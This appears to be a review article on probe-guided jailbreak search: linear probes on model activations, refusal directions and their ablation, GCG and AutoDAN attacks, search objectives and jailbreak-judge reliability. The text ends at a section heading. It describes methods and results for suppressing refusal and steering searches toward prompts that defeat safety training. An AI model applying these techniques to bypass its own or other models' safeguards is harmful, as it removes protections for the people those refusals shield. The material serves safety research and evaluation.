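# Linear probes as guides for jailbreak search in language models

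## Refusals, jailbreaks and linear probes

A probe-guided jailbreak is an attack on a language model that uses a small classifier of the model's internal state to select which prompts an automatic search pursues. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Declining such a request is a *refusal*, and a *jailbreak* is an input or intervention that makes the model comply anyway. The classifier is a *linear probe*, which uses the model's internal state partway through processing a prompt to estimate the probability that the model will refuse. The search program produces many variants of a prompt, keeps those with the lowest predicted probability of refusal and varies them again. It stops when a variant gets the disallowed answer or the search budget runs out.

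The technique combines two separate lines of research. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have used probes as measuring instruments since the mid-2010s. Since 2023, researchers studying weaknesses in model safeguards have built programs that write jailbreaks with little human help. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) put a probe inside one of those programs. They presented the result as a stress test, reasoning that if a probe's readings can steer a search, the signal behind them is useful for more than description.

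### From prompt to activation

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the tokens before it.

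In a chat product, the user's text is only part of the prompt. The software wraps it in a template, with the developer's standing instructions before it and a marker that opens the assistant's turn after it, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

The model first turns each token into a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

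h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Attn is the attention module, which carries information from one token position to another. MLP is the multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. The running total h is the *residual stream*. Because every step is an addition, the stream at layer 12 equals the starting vectors plus everything that layers 1 to 12 have added. Below, an *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position.

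A prompt of 50 tokens in a model of 32 layers therefore yields 1,600 residual-stream activations. Most work on refusal uses only those at the last prompt token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire prompt. The model also computes the first token of its reply from this position, so any information about the request that it uses to begin the reply should be available there. In a chat template, this last token usually belongs to the closing marker and is the same for every request, so differences between activations there come from the preceding tokens.

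Language models have no component designed for refusing requests. Developers add this behaviour after the main training, mostly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on requests paired with the responses they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative responses, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both methods shape the model's outputs without specifying how it produces them, so researchers have had to examine trained models to find out whether they contain a readable sign of a coming refusal.

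### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the instrument for image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a building's worth of layers: each takes a reading and none alters what it measures. For a yes-or-no property such as refusal, the probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

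Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results. The probe adds b to this sum, and the sigmoid converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (1, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 1 and p is about 0.73. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

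To fit w and b, a researcher collects prompts with labels, y = 1 for those in the refusal class and y = 0 for the rest, runs each through the model and stores the activation at the chosen layer. An optimiser then looks for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy

−(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ],

a penalty that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. The problem is convex, which means the optimiser cannot get stuck in a merely local minimum. The language model stays frozen throughout. Only the probe's own numbers change, a few thousand of them against the model's billions, so fitting is cheap enough to repeat at every layer and compare the results on prompts held back from training.

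The labels need more care than the arithmetic. Collu and colleagues gathered 4,982 prompts of the kind models refuse and 5,000 harmless ones. Harmful and harmless collections tend to differ in tone and phrasing, and a probe will happily separate them on that basis alone, so the team had another language model rewrite each prompt in the style of one from the opposite class. They also grouped similar prompts before splitting the data, to keep near-duplicates of the training prompts out of the test set. (A cruder route skips the fitting and subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones; the result is the *refusal direction*, the subject of the next section.)

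### Why accuracy does not show use

If a probe classifies held-out prompts correctly 95% of the time, the activations contain information that correlates with refusal, but the model may not use that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the procedure. The model and the probe learn separate tasks in separate steps, and the probe is trained on stored activations, so the experiment doesn't measure what the model does with them.

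In an early experiment, Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Passing the images through the network's random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The probes could therefore identify most of the digits even though the untrained network made no use of digit identity.

One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher shuffles the labels and trains the probe again. If the probe does nearly as well on the shuffled labels, its accuracy reflects its capacity to memorise. Linear probes generally pass this check better than more complex ones, which is much of their appeal. Refusal depends on the whole prompt, however, and Belinkov notes that the check suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is less clear.

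Even a probe that passes can be detecting information the network doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that networks pick up properties incidentally. Probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the network's task. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result in models trained on strings of balanced brackets. Probes could decode how deeply a bracket was nested, but deleting the part of the activation they relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

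Deletion of this kind is the usual test of use. For a single probe direction w it replaces h with

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes everything lying along w, and the researcher then watches what the model does. Belinkov's review reports mixed results from such interventions on activations. In one study, altering activations with the help of a probe improved a model's handling of subject-verb agreement, so the probe had evidently found something the model used. In another, the removal of easily readable properties did not reliably hurt performance. A null result is weak evidence in any case, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

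The experiment most relevant to probe-guided search is about truthfulness. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into thousands of components called features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each one. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

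The main concern for an attacker is that a prompt can lower p by changing only what the probe reads, without changing what affects the model's behavior. The value of p alone doesn't show whether this has happened. This is a bigger problem for a search than for a detector, because a detector only has to classify the inputs it receives, while a search looks for inputs that lower p by any available route. How much a given probe helps a search therefore has to be tested by experiment, since the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to it.

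### Access, and two earlier attacks

Reading activations requires *white-box* access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal computations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. A customer of a commercial service normally has *black-box* access and sees only outputs. The attacker in Collu and colleagues' study reads activations but does not change the model's weights, training data or safeguards. A prompt found this way may later work on another model whose internals are hidden, which is called *transfer*.

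Probe-guided methods inherit most of their machinery from two attacks of 2023. Zou and colleagues' Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, leaves the user's request as it stands and appends a string of tokens to it. A search needs an *objective*, a number to raise or lower, and theirs was the probability of a *target string*: a short affirmative opening that repeats the request as though the model were about to fulfil it. In symbols, GCG minimises

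L = −log p(target string | prompt).

The search targeted an affirmative opening because it fits any request, whereas a complete harmful answer would have tied the search to one request and one wording. The authors' intuition was that a model that has begun by agreeing will tend to continue.

The search is difficult because tokens are discrete, so they can't be adjusted by tiny amounts like the pixels of an image. Trying every replacement at every position would take far too long. GCG uses the gradient, the rate at which L would change if each token could vary continuously, to shortlist promising swaps. It then runs a sample of them through the model to get their true loss, keeps the single best swap, and repeats the process. The resulting suffixes are mostly gibberish.

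Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed *AutoDAN* to produce prompts that read like ordinary language, partly because filters catch gibberish easily. Their genetic algorithm starts from a jailbreak prompt written by a person and has a language model paraphrase it into a population of variants. Each variant's score is again the log-probability of an affirmative target string. The best variants pass unchanged into the next generation, while the others exchange sentences, take on words that have scored well elsewhere and are paraphrased further. AutoDAN needs no gradients, so Collu and colleagues call it a black-box method. Liu and colleagues call their main experiments white-box, which seems more accurate because the score depends on the exact probability of a chosen string, which a chat window does not display.

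Both programs therefore optimize a proxy for what the attacker wants, the probability of a target string. A model can open agreeably and then go off topic, or it can give real help after a quite different first sentence. Zou and colleagues also saw the proxy diverge from the goal during a GCG run, as the loss on the models under attack kept falling slowly while success on other models rose and then began to fall. Probe-guided search keeps the loop of proposing, scoring and selecting, but it scores candidates with a probe's output instead of the target string's probability.

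### Counting successes

Papers report results as an *attack success rate*, the share of test requests for which a judge rules that the model gave the disallowed help. The judge may be a person, a keyword rule or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that this rate counts requests rather than attempts. If a method gets K independent attempts at a request, each with probability p₀ of success, and one success is enough, the request counts as broken with probability 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ. At p₀ = 0.01, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but at least one of 392 attempts succeeds 98% of the time.

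The figure of 392 comes from an earlier paper's comparison, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG but allowed its own method 392 responses per request and GCG only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a baseline with no attack. They sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with high randomness, and found at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in a large earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge. Any search that tests many candidates, with or without a probe, therefore has to beat repeated sampling of unaltered requests before its success can be credited to the search method.

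Judges are the other source of trouble. The keyword rule counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. It is fast and repeatable, and it never checks whether the response answers the request. A model judge reads the response against written criteria. In the StrongREJECT scheme, for example, the judge decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, s and c, from 1 to 5. The score is

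(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8.

The keyword rule counts a fluent reply on the wrong subject as a success because it contains no apology, while a judge applying the criteria sensibly gives it close to zero. The rule can also count a reply as a refusal when the model gives the disallowed help with a warning, because such a reply may contain one of the listed phrases. Liu and colleagues found that the keyword rule gave a higher success rate than the model judge on Vicuna, an early open chat model (98% against 92%), and a lower one on Llama 2 (61% against 66%).

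Those gaps are small. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found far larger ones when they ran eight attacks on three open models and applied three judges: the keyword rule, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT criteria. Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data scored 96% by keywords and under 3% by the model judge. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses turned out to be the request itself, translated back into English. Their results for GCG and AutoDAN, on 50 requests per model, were these:

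| Attack | Model | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Llama 2 | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| GCG | Vicuna | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| GCG | Qwen3 | 74% | 24% | 28% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| AutoDAN | Qwen3 | 86% | 16% | 46% |

On Vicuna, GCG scores well above AutoDAN under the classifier but below it under the model judge. Even without an attack, Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests by the model judge's count. The study had no human labels to show which judge was right. In a separate test of repeated, unaltered requests to Llama 2, however, one of the study's authors informally judged that about 42% of requests succeeded, much closer to the model judge's 50% than to the keyword rule's 100%.

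Results for the same attack also vary from paper to paper. For GCG against single requests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Zou and colleagues reported a 56% success rate, relying in part on human judgement. Liu and colleagues measured 45% by keywords. Nguyen and colleagues, with a shorter search, measured 34% by keywords and 18% with the model judge. The requests and budgets differ, so none of these numbers is the success rate of GCG in general.

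Using the same judge on both sides of a comparison helps less than one would expect. If the true success rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected measured rate is

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Take two models that both yield on exactly half of the requests, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If its errors on one model are mostly false alarms (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3) and on the other mostly misses (0.76 and 0.16), the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. Error rates can differ between attacks in the same way. Gibberish suffixes, in particular, may provoke confused responses that judges mistake for compliance, which would flatter GCG beside a method that writes readable prompts.

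## How refusal is represented, and whether one direction captures it

A probe can guide a search only if the part of the activation it reads is tied to what makes the model refuse. The best-known evidence for such a part comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, removing one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later researchers have mostly accepted that such directions exist but disagree about how much of refusal any single direction accounts for.

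### Removing and adding the refusal direction

The method starts from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At a given layer and token position, the team averages the activations h(x) over each set and subtracts:

r = (1/N₊) Σ₊ h(x) − (1/N₋) Σ₋ h(x)

The first sum runs over the N₊ harmful instructions and the second over the N₋ harmless ones. The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Repeating the calculation at every layer, and at every template token after the user's text, gives 160 candidate vectors for a model with 32 layers and five such tokens. The team tests each candidate on separate instructions and keeps the one that best suppresses refusal when removed and best produces it when added, while changing little else. The refusal direction is therefore chosen by its effect on the model's behaviour, whereas fitting a probe involves no test of behaviour.

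The researchers remove the direction using the deletion formula given earlier for probe weights, with r in place of w. They apply it at every layer and token position so that later layers cannot reintroduce the direction. They add the direction by setting h′ = h + r only at the layer r came from. This shifts the average activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones.

The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and a separate classifier found unsafe content in the replies. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless requests. When asked for the physical benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

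The team also built the removal into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent, and tested it on 159 requests from the HarmBench test set. Three Qwen models gave disallowed help on 78% to 84% of them, compared with 7% to 10% without the edit. Three edited Llama 2 models did so on 61% to 80% without the developer's system prompt, but on only 4% to 23% with it. Something other than the removed direction probably sustains refusals when the system prompt is present. Side effects were small. The largest model of each family stayed within 1.5 points of its original score on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, though it lost 1 to 3.5 points on a test of truthfulness whose questions come close to refusal topics.

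These experiments support a causal claim that a probe's accuracy can't. A probe may classify prompts well by reading information the model ignores. In the removal experiment the prompt, the weights and the decoding method all stay the same, so a different reply must result from the edit. One might still suspect that any damage to the activations would break refusal. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, checked this by removing up to ten random directions from the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, and their refusal rates did not move. (The check was less clean on the 1.7-billion version, where random removals raised compliance from 22% to 45%.)

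The causal evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Removing r largely stops models from refusing, and adding r is enough to make them refuse, but other vectors could have the same effects. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction may represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

Evidence about r also doesn't necessarily apply to a probe's weights w. If the activations in both classes are roughly normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹r. Fitting the probe reduces the influence of directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, so w can point well away from r, even if the two nearly coincide in some small models.

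An attacker who can only write prompts needs text that has the same effect as the edit. Arditi and colleagues appended a GCG-style suffix, optimised for the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen, to 128 harmful requests and compared it with random suffixes of equal length. The last token's activation stayed strongly aligned with r under the random suffixes, but the optimised suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contribute most to r normally attend to the request, and the optimised suffix diverted their attention to itself. This is one suffix on one small model, but it shows that a prompt alone can lower the quantity that the edits manipulate.

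### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compared harmful prompts that succeeded as jailbreaks with harmful prompts that failed, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open-weight models. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. A model judge labelled each reply, and the team trained probes to predict the label from the last prompt token's activation, averaged over layers. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would score 50%.

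On test prompts made with the same 35 methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% of the time on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 7B. The team then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method mostly averaged under 70% and was often worse than guessing. Probes with hidden layers failed in the same way as linear ones. Only Ministral, which had no explicit safety training, gave consistently better results.

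Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms, but their probes may instead have learned to recognise each jailbreak method. Success rates varied widely between methods. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe that only recognised the method could therefore predict success quite well on familiar attacks, but would have no basis for predicting it on a new one. The held-out test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Under either, a probe trained on known jailbreaks is a poor guide to unfamiliar prompts.

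The team also used its probes to edit activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. The linear edit added a multiple of w to every activation in a middle layer. The nonlinear edit used a small neural network as the probe and followed the gradient of its output, adjusting each activation in several steps until the network predicted success. The nonlinear edits had a larger and more reliable effect, nearly doubling the baseline success rate. The researchers kept only settings that preserved general-knowledge scores, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the increase.

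They take the gap as evidence that the relevant features are non-linear. But the two edits differ in more than the shape of the probe. The linear edit shifts every activation by the same vector, while the non-linear edit computes a separate correction for each one. The researchers could also choose among 24 combinations of settings for the non-linear edit, compared with five strengths for the linear one. Some of the advantage may come from that flexibility, especially since the two kinds of probe differed only modestly in accuracy.

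This is all consistent with the experiments on r, because a direction can separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones even if it cannot rank many disguised versions of the same request by their chance of success.

### One direction, several, or a cone

Taking the difference of two averages can only ever produce one vector per layer and position. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions instead. They start from a random vector and adjust it by gradient descent until adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, and removal leaves harmless replies as they were. They then extend the search to a whole region, a cone:

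C = { λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ : every λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero }

The vectors b are at right angles to each other, and the search is designed to make every direction in the cone pass the same tests. Cones of up to five dimensions were found in every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions sampled from a cone got worse as its dimension grew, and more quickly in smaller models.

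Five perpendicular directions might still act through one mechanism, because later layers mix directions that are separate in earlier layers. The team found that removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers, so it set a stricter test. Two directions are *representationally independent* if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this standard and still controlled refusal. Each was weaker than r, but on Gemma 2 2B, removing four together was more effective than removing r.

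A search that only requires directions to work may find some that the model never uses itself. To test whether prompts could influence such a direction, Wollschläger and colleagues ran GCG with an extra term that rewarded suffixes for suppressing an independent direction. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. The objective still included the usual affirmative target, so the 36% can't be attributed to suppressing the direction alone, but the experiment does show that prompts can suppress it.

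Winninger's experiments measure how insufficient one direction is. He fits a non-linear classifier to harmful and harmless prompts, extracts the directions along which its output changes fastest, and removes the top one, three or five. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each model then gave disallowed help.

| Model | Unedited | r removed | Top direction removed | Top three | Top five |
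|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Winninger attributes the pattern to model size, but size can't fully explain it. Removing r worked on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is about as large as Qwen 3 8B, and Arditi and colleagues had success with a 72-billion-parameter model. The Qwen 3 models also write out long reasoning before they answer, which may matter as much. The 14-billion model is hard to explain either way, because removing even five directions leaves most of its refusals in place. Either there are more directions or the method found poor ones. Winninger also warns that rewording the judge's instructions can change its scores.

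In his other tests, the leading direction mattered most. Removing the others but not this one was far less effective, and it was the only one that reliably caused refusals when added. The second caused a few before the output turned to nonsense, and the rest did almost nothing. The number of refusal directions therefore depends on whether we count those that matter when removed or those that cause refusals when added. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) gives evidence that more than one matters when removed. In one comparison, ablating several related directions, drawn from different parts of the harmful cluster, had a 92% success rate, compared with 75% for a single direction.

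Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, varied the kind of refusal instead, computing a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, requests too vague to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. At the strengths reported for Gemma 2 9B, all 11 pushed the refusal rate above 90% on both kinds of prompt. Differences between directions are hard to detect when nearly everything is refused, though the team saw a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

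Removing the directions again showed differences between them. After the safety direction was removed, 30% to 50% of the refusals in the non-safety categories remained. On a common pool of refused prompts from three models, most single-category directions reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals, while a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87%. The mixed direction is also a single vector, so part of the apparent need for many directions came from estimating each one on 32 prompts of one type. Joad and colleagues explain the pattern using sparse autoencoders, which show a core of features common to all the categories and a long tail of features specific to one topic or style.

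### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Models nearly always refuse plain harmful requests and answer plain harmless ones, so a direction computed from these requests could represent either the harm in the request or the coming refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing marker, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse.

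The researchers computed a direction at each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either direction to a harmless request produced refusals, so that test could not show that the two differ. They therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

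In the comments on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" is an answer, and that a direction controlling refusal should make the model decline the question. The authors replied that the name describes a function and that the direction mostly brings out refusal-like tokens. On that reading, the direction is tied more closely to the opening words of a reply than to any decision about the request. Labunets (2026) offers a possible explanation in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, he traced the refusal direction to the training signal from the first token of refusals, and he linked its concentration in few dimensions to the repetitive openings of training refusals.

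Studies disagree about which signal jailbreaks suppress. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal overall, while some left the harmfulness signal high. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had reported that successful jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal in most models, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. The paper validated its harmfulness direction by adding it to harmless questions and getting refusals. A refusal direction would pass the same test, so some of the disagreement may be about what the directions are called.

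*HARC* (2026) compares how three jailbreak attacks affect a model's refusal and harmfulness signals. A persona prompt known as DAN lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, lowered both. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, pushed the harmfulness signal below zero and succeeded even though the refusal signal was active.

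The tightest controls are in the work of Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same roleplay. Let c₀ be the average difference between harmful and harmless activations without the roleplay, and c₁ the difference with it. Their score is

ρ = (c₁·c₀) / ‖c₀‖²,

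which is about 1 if the roleplay leaves the contrast at full strength and about 0 if it erases it. In the tokens of the request the contrast stayed strong. In the template tokens just before the reply it shrank, and where the researchers could compare the two groups, it was weaker for the requests whose refusal the roleplay had overturned than for those still refused. Edits that undid the roleplay's effect on these late activations restored refusals, including on requests the team had kept out of the calculation. The information that a request is harmful can thus survive in one part of the prompt and lose its influence on the reply.

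The two signals are more tightly coupled in some models than in others. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) found that steering Qwen 2.5 and Mistral towards a harmful reading of the input led to a refusal in more than 93% of cases where the reading changed. It also found that, without the attention heads that carry out refusal, even very large increases in the harm signal produced no additional refusals.

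### Hewitt's objection

Kirch and colleagues argue for non-linear features, but most of the other studies, including those that find several directions, assume that directions are the right unit of description. Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026) attacks that assumption. The hypothesis is that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In the version Hewitt quotes, a stronger concept is represented by a longer vector in the same direction, and two concepts together are represented by the sum of their vectors.

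Hewitt tested both parts by training steering vectors with gradient descent. He found a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, one of which was writing in a negative tone, depending on which of four multipliers scaled it. He also trained two vectors, each of which steered well towards its own task, whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

An obvious objection is that he built these vectors to behave badly, whereas a difference of averages comes from the model's ordinary activity. He answers that averages in high-dimensional spaces are also odd, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on "naturalness" should define it. It is reasonable to ask for that definition, but his experiments prove only that badly behaved directions exist, not that the refusal direction is one of them. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

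A better reply is that linear tools rely on a much weaker assumption than the hypothesis. Hewitt himself grants that linear probes and additive steering work well. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) divide the hypothesis into two claims, that activations contain features as linear components and that a linear function can read them back out. The first claim can hold without the second. If only k of m features are active at once, on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons can store all m linearly, provided the decoder may be non-linear. A probe needs only the second claim to hold, and only for one property on the prompts where it is used.

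Simple calculus points the same way. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance:

f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + ∇f(h)·δ

A model's tendency to refuse could therefore depend on its activations in a complicated way overall and still closely follow one direction among similar prompts. That approximation may fail on less similar prompts, so the direction may become less reliable as a search moves away from its starting point.

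### What each view predicts for a guided search

Almost all of these accounts imply that a probe that reads the last prompt token should help sort the first few candidates. The accounts differ on what happens once the search has driven the predicted probability of refusal, p, close to zero.

If one direction controls refusal and the probe's weights lie along it, jailbreak success should keep rising as p falls, and the same probe should work on prompts of very different styles. If there are several directions, the gains should level off, because the others would keep the model refusing after the search had removed the component that the probe measures. Winninger's results suggest that this would happen sooner on Qwen 3 8B than on Qwen 2.5 7B. Training the probe on many kinds of refusal should delay the plateau, since the mixed direction did much better in Joad and colleagues' experiments.

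Where harmfulness and refusal are separate, the search's outcome depends on which one the probe has learned, and training it on the usual plain harmful and harmless prompts leaves that unclear. A search that lowers a harmfulness reading is likely to drift towards prompts that have become innocuous, which the model answers without giving disallowed help. It would also discard roleplay prompts like those Chowdhury and colleagues studied if the probe still detected the harm visible in the request. A search that lowers a refusal reading avoids that mistake but would wrongly reject prompts like PAIR's, which succeed while the refusal signal is active.

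Kirch and colleagues' results imply that the probe would rank candidates well while they resembled its training prompts, but would lose accuracy as the search produced new kinds, possibly until it did worse than chance. Retraining it on the search's own candidates would then help more than a better initial fit. Hewitt's experiments concern edits to activations, so they don't directly predict results for prompts, but they weaken the case for treating distance along a direction as a measure of degree: a candidate with p = 0.0001 may be no closer to compliance than one with p = 0.01.

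## Turning a probe's output into a search objective

A judge's verdicts help little early in a search. If the model refuses all 100 candidate prompts in the first round, the verdicts are identical and give no reason to keep one prompt over another. A probe gives the prompts different scores. One may get p = 0.99 and another p = 0.80 even though the model refuses both, so the search can drop the first and vary the second.

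The gradation comes from the probe's geometry. The sum inside the sigmoid, z = w·h + b, is the signed distance from the activation h to the boundary where p = 0.5, multiplied by the length of w. As a candidate's activation moves towards the boundary and past it, p falls. However, the training labels are only 0s and 1s, so no training example establishes that a prompt at 0.80 is closer to acceptance than one at 0.99. The ordering of refused prompts is therefore an extrapolation that may or may not hold. When a probe separates its two classes almost perfectly, few training prompts have middling scores, but a search has to cross that middle region.

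Most probe objectives fit one general form, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

J(x) = Σₗ αₗ φ(pₗ(x)) + λR(x)

Here pₗ(x) is the probability that the probe at layer l assigns to the unwanted class for prompt x, αₗ is that layer's weight, and φ is any increasing function. R penalises something else the attacker wants to avoid, such as unreadable text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Collu and colleagues' search, Mechanistic AutoDAN, uses the simplest case, with one layer, φ(p) = p and no penalty. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) use a broader objective in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, a weighted sum of distances between activations and the regions where the attacker wants them. A probe can define such a region. Their method, Subspace Rerouting, has a probe-based version that sums φ(p) = −log(1 −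 p) over several layers.

With a single probe and no penalty, the choice of φ doesn't affect which candidates rank highest, because an increasing function preserves their order. It matters when J has several terms. With φ(p) = p, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 counts ten times as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. With φ(p) = log p, the second fall counts about six times as much as the first.

### What the target string misses

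The target string's log-probability is graded too, so gradation alone is no argument for a probe. The difference is in what the score measures. As *AdvPrefix* (2024) points out, the probability of an opening is a sum over every reply that begins with it:

p(opening | prompt) = Σ p(opening + continuation | prompt)

The sum therefore includes unhelpful replies that open agreeably and omits helpful ones that open differently. Even when the researchers inserted the opening into the reply, many of the replies failed.

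Suppose one prompt produces the target opening 30% of the time, and the model helps in a third of those replies and in no others. A second prompt produces the opening only 1% of the time, but the model helps in half of its replies, nearly all of which begin with different words. Scored by the probability of the target opening, the first prompt rates 30 times higher, although the second is five times as likely to get help.

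Two studies found this kind of mismatch in actual searches. *Don't Say No* (2024) sampled 50 suffixes at intervals during a GCG run and found that the suffix with the lowest target-string loss was not the most successful. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) compared the losses of successful and failed suffixes on Vicuna 13B. A high loss usually meant failure, but among suffixes with a low loss, successes and failures overlapped heavily. The study identified successes by keywords, so some may have been off-topic replies. Even so, the result suggests that target-string loss is more useful for eliminating weak candidates than for choosing between promising ones.

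With a probe, the search doesn't have to target specific wording, and it needs only the activation at the end of the prompt. But the probe's score is also a proxy, since it measures how closely a candidate's activation resembles those of one class of training prompts.

### Four kinds of label

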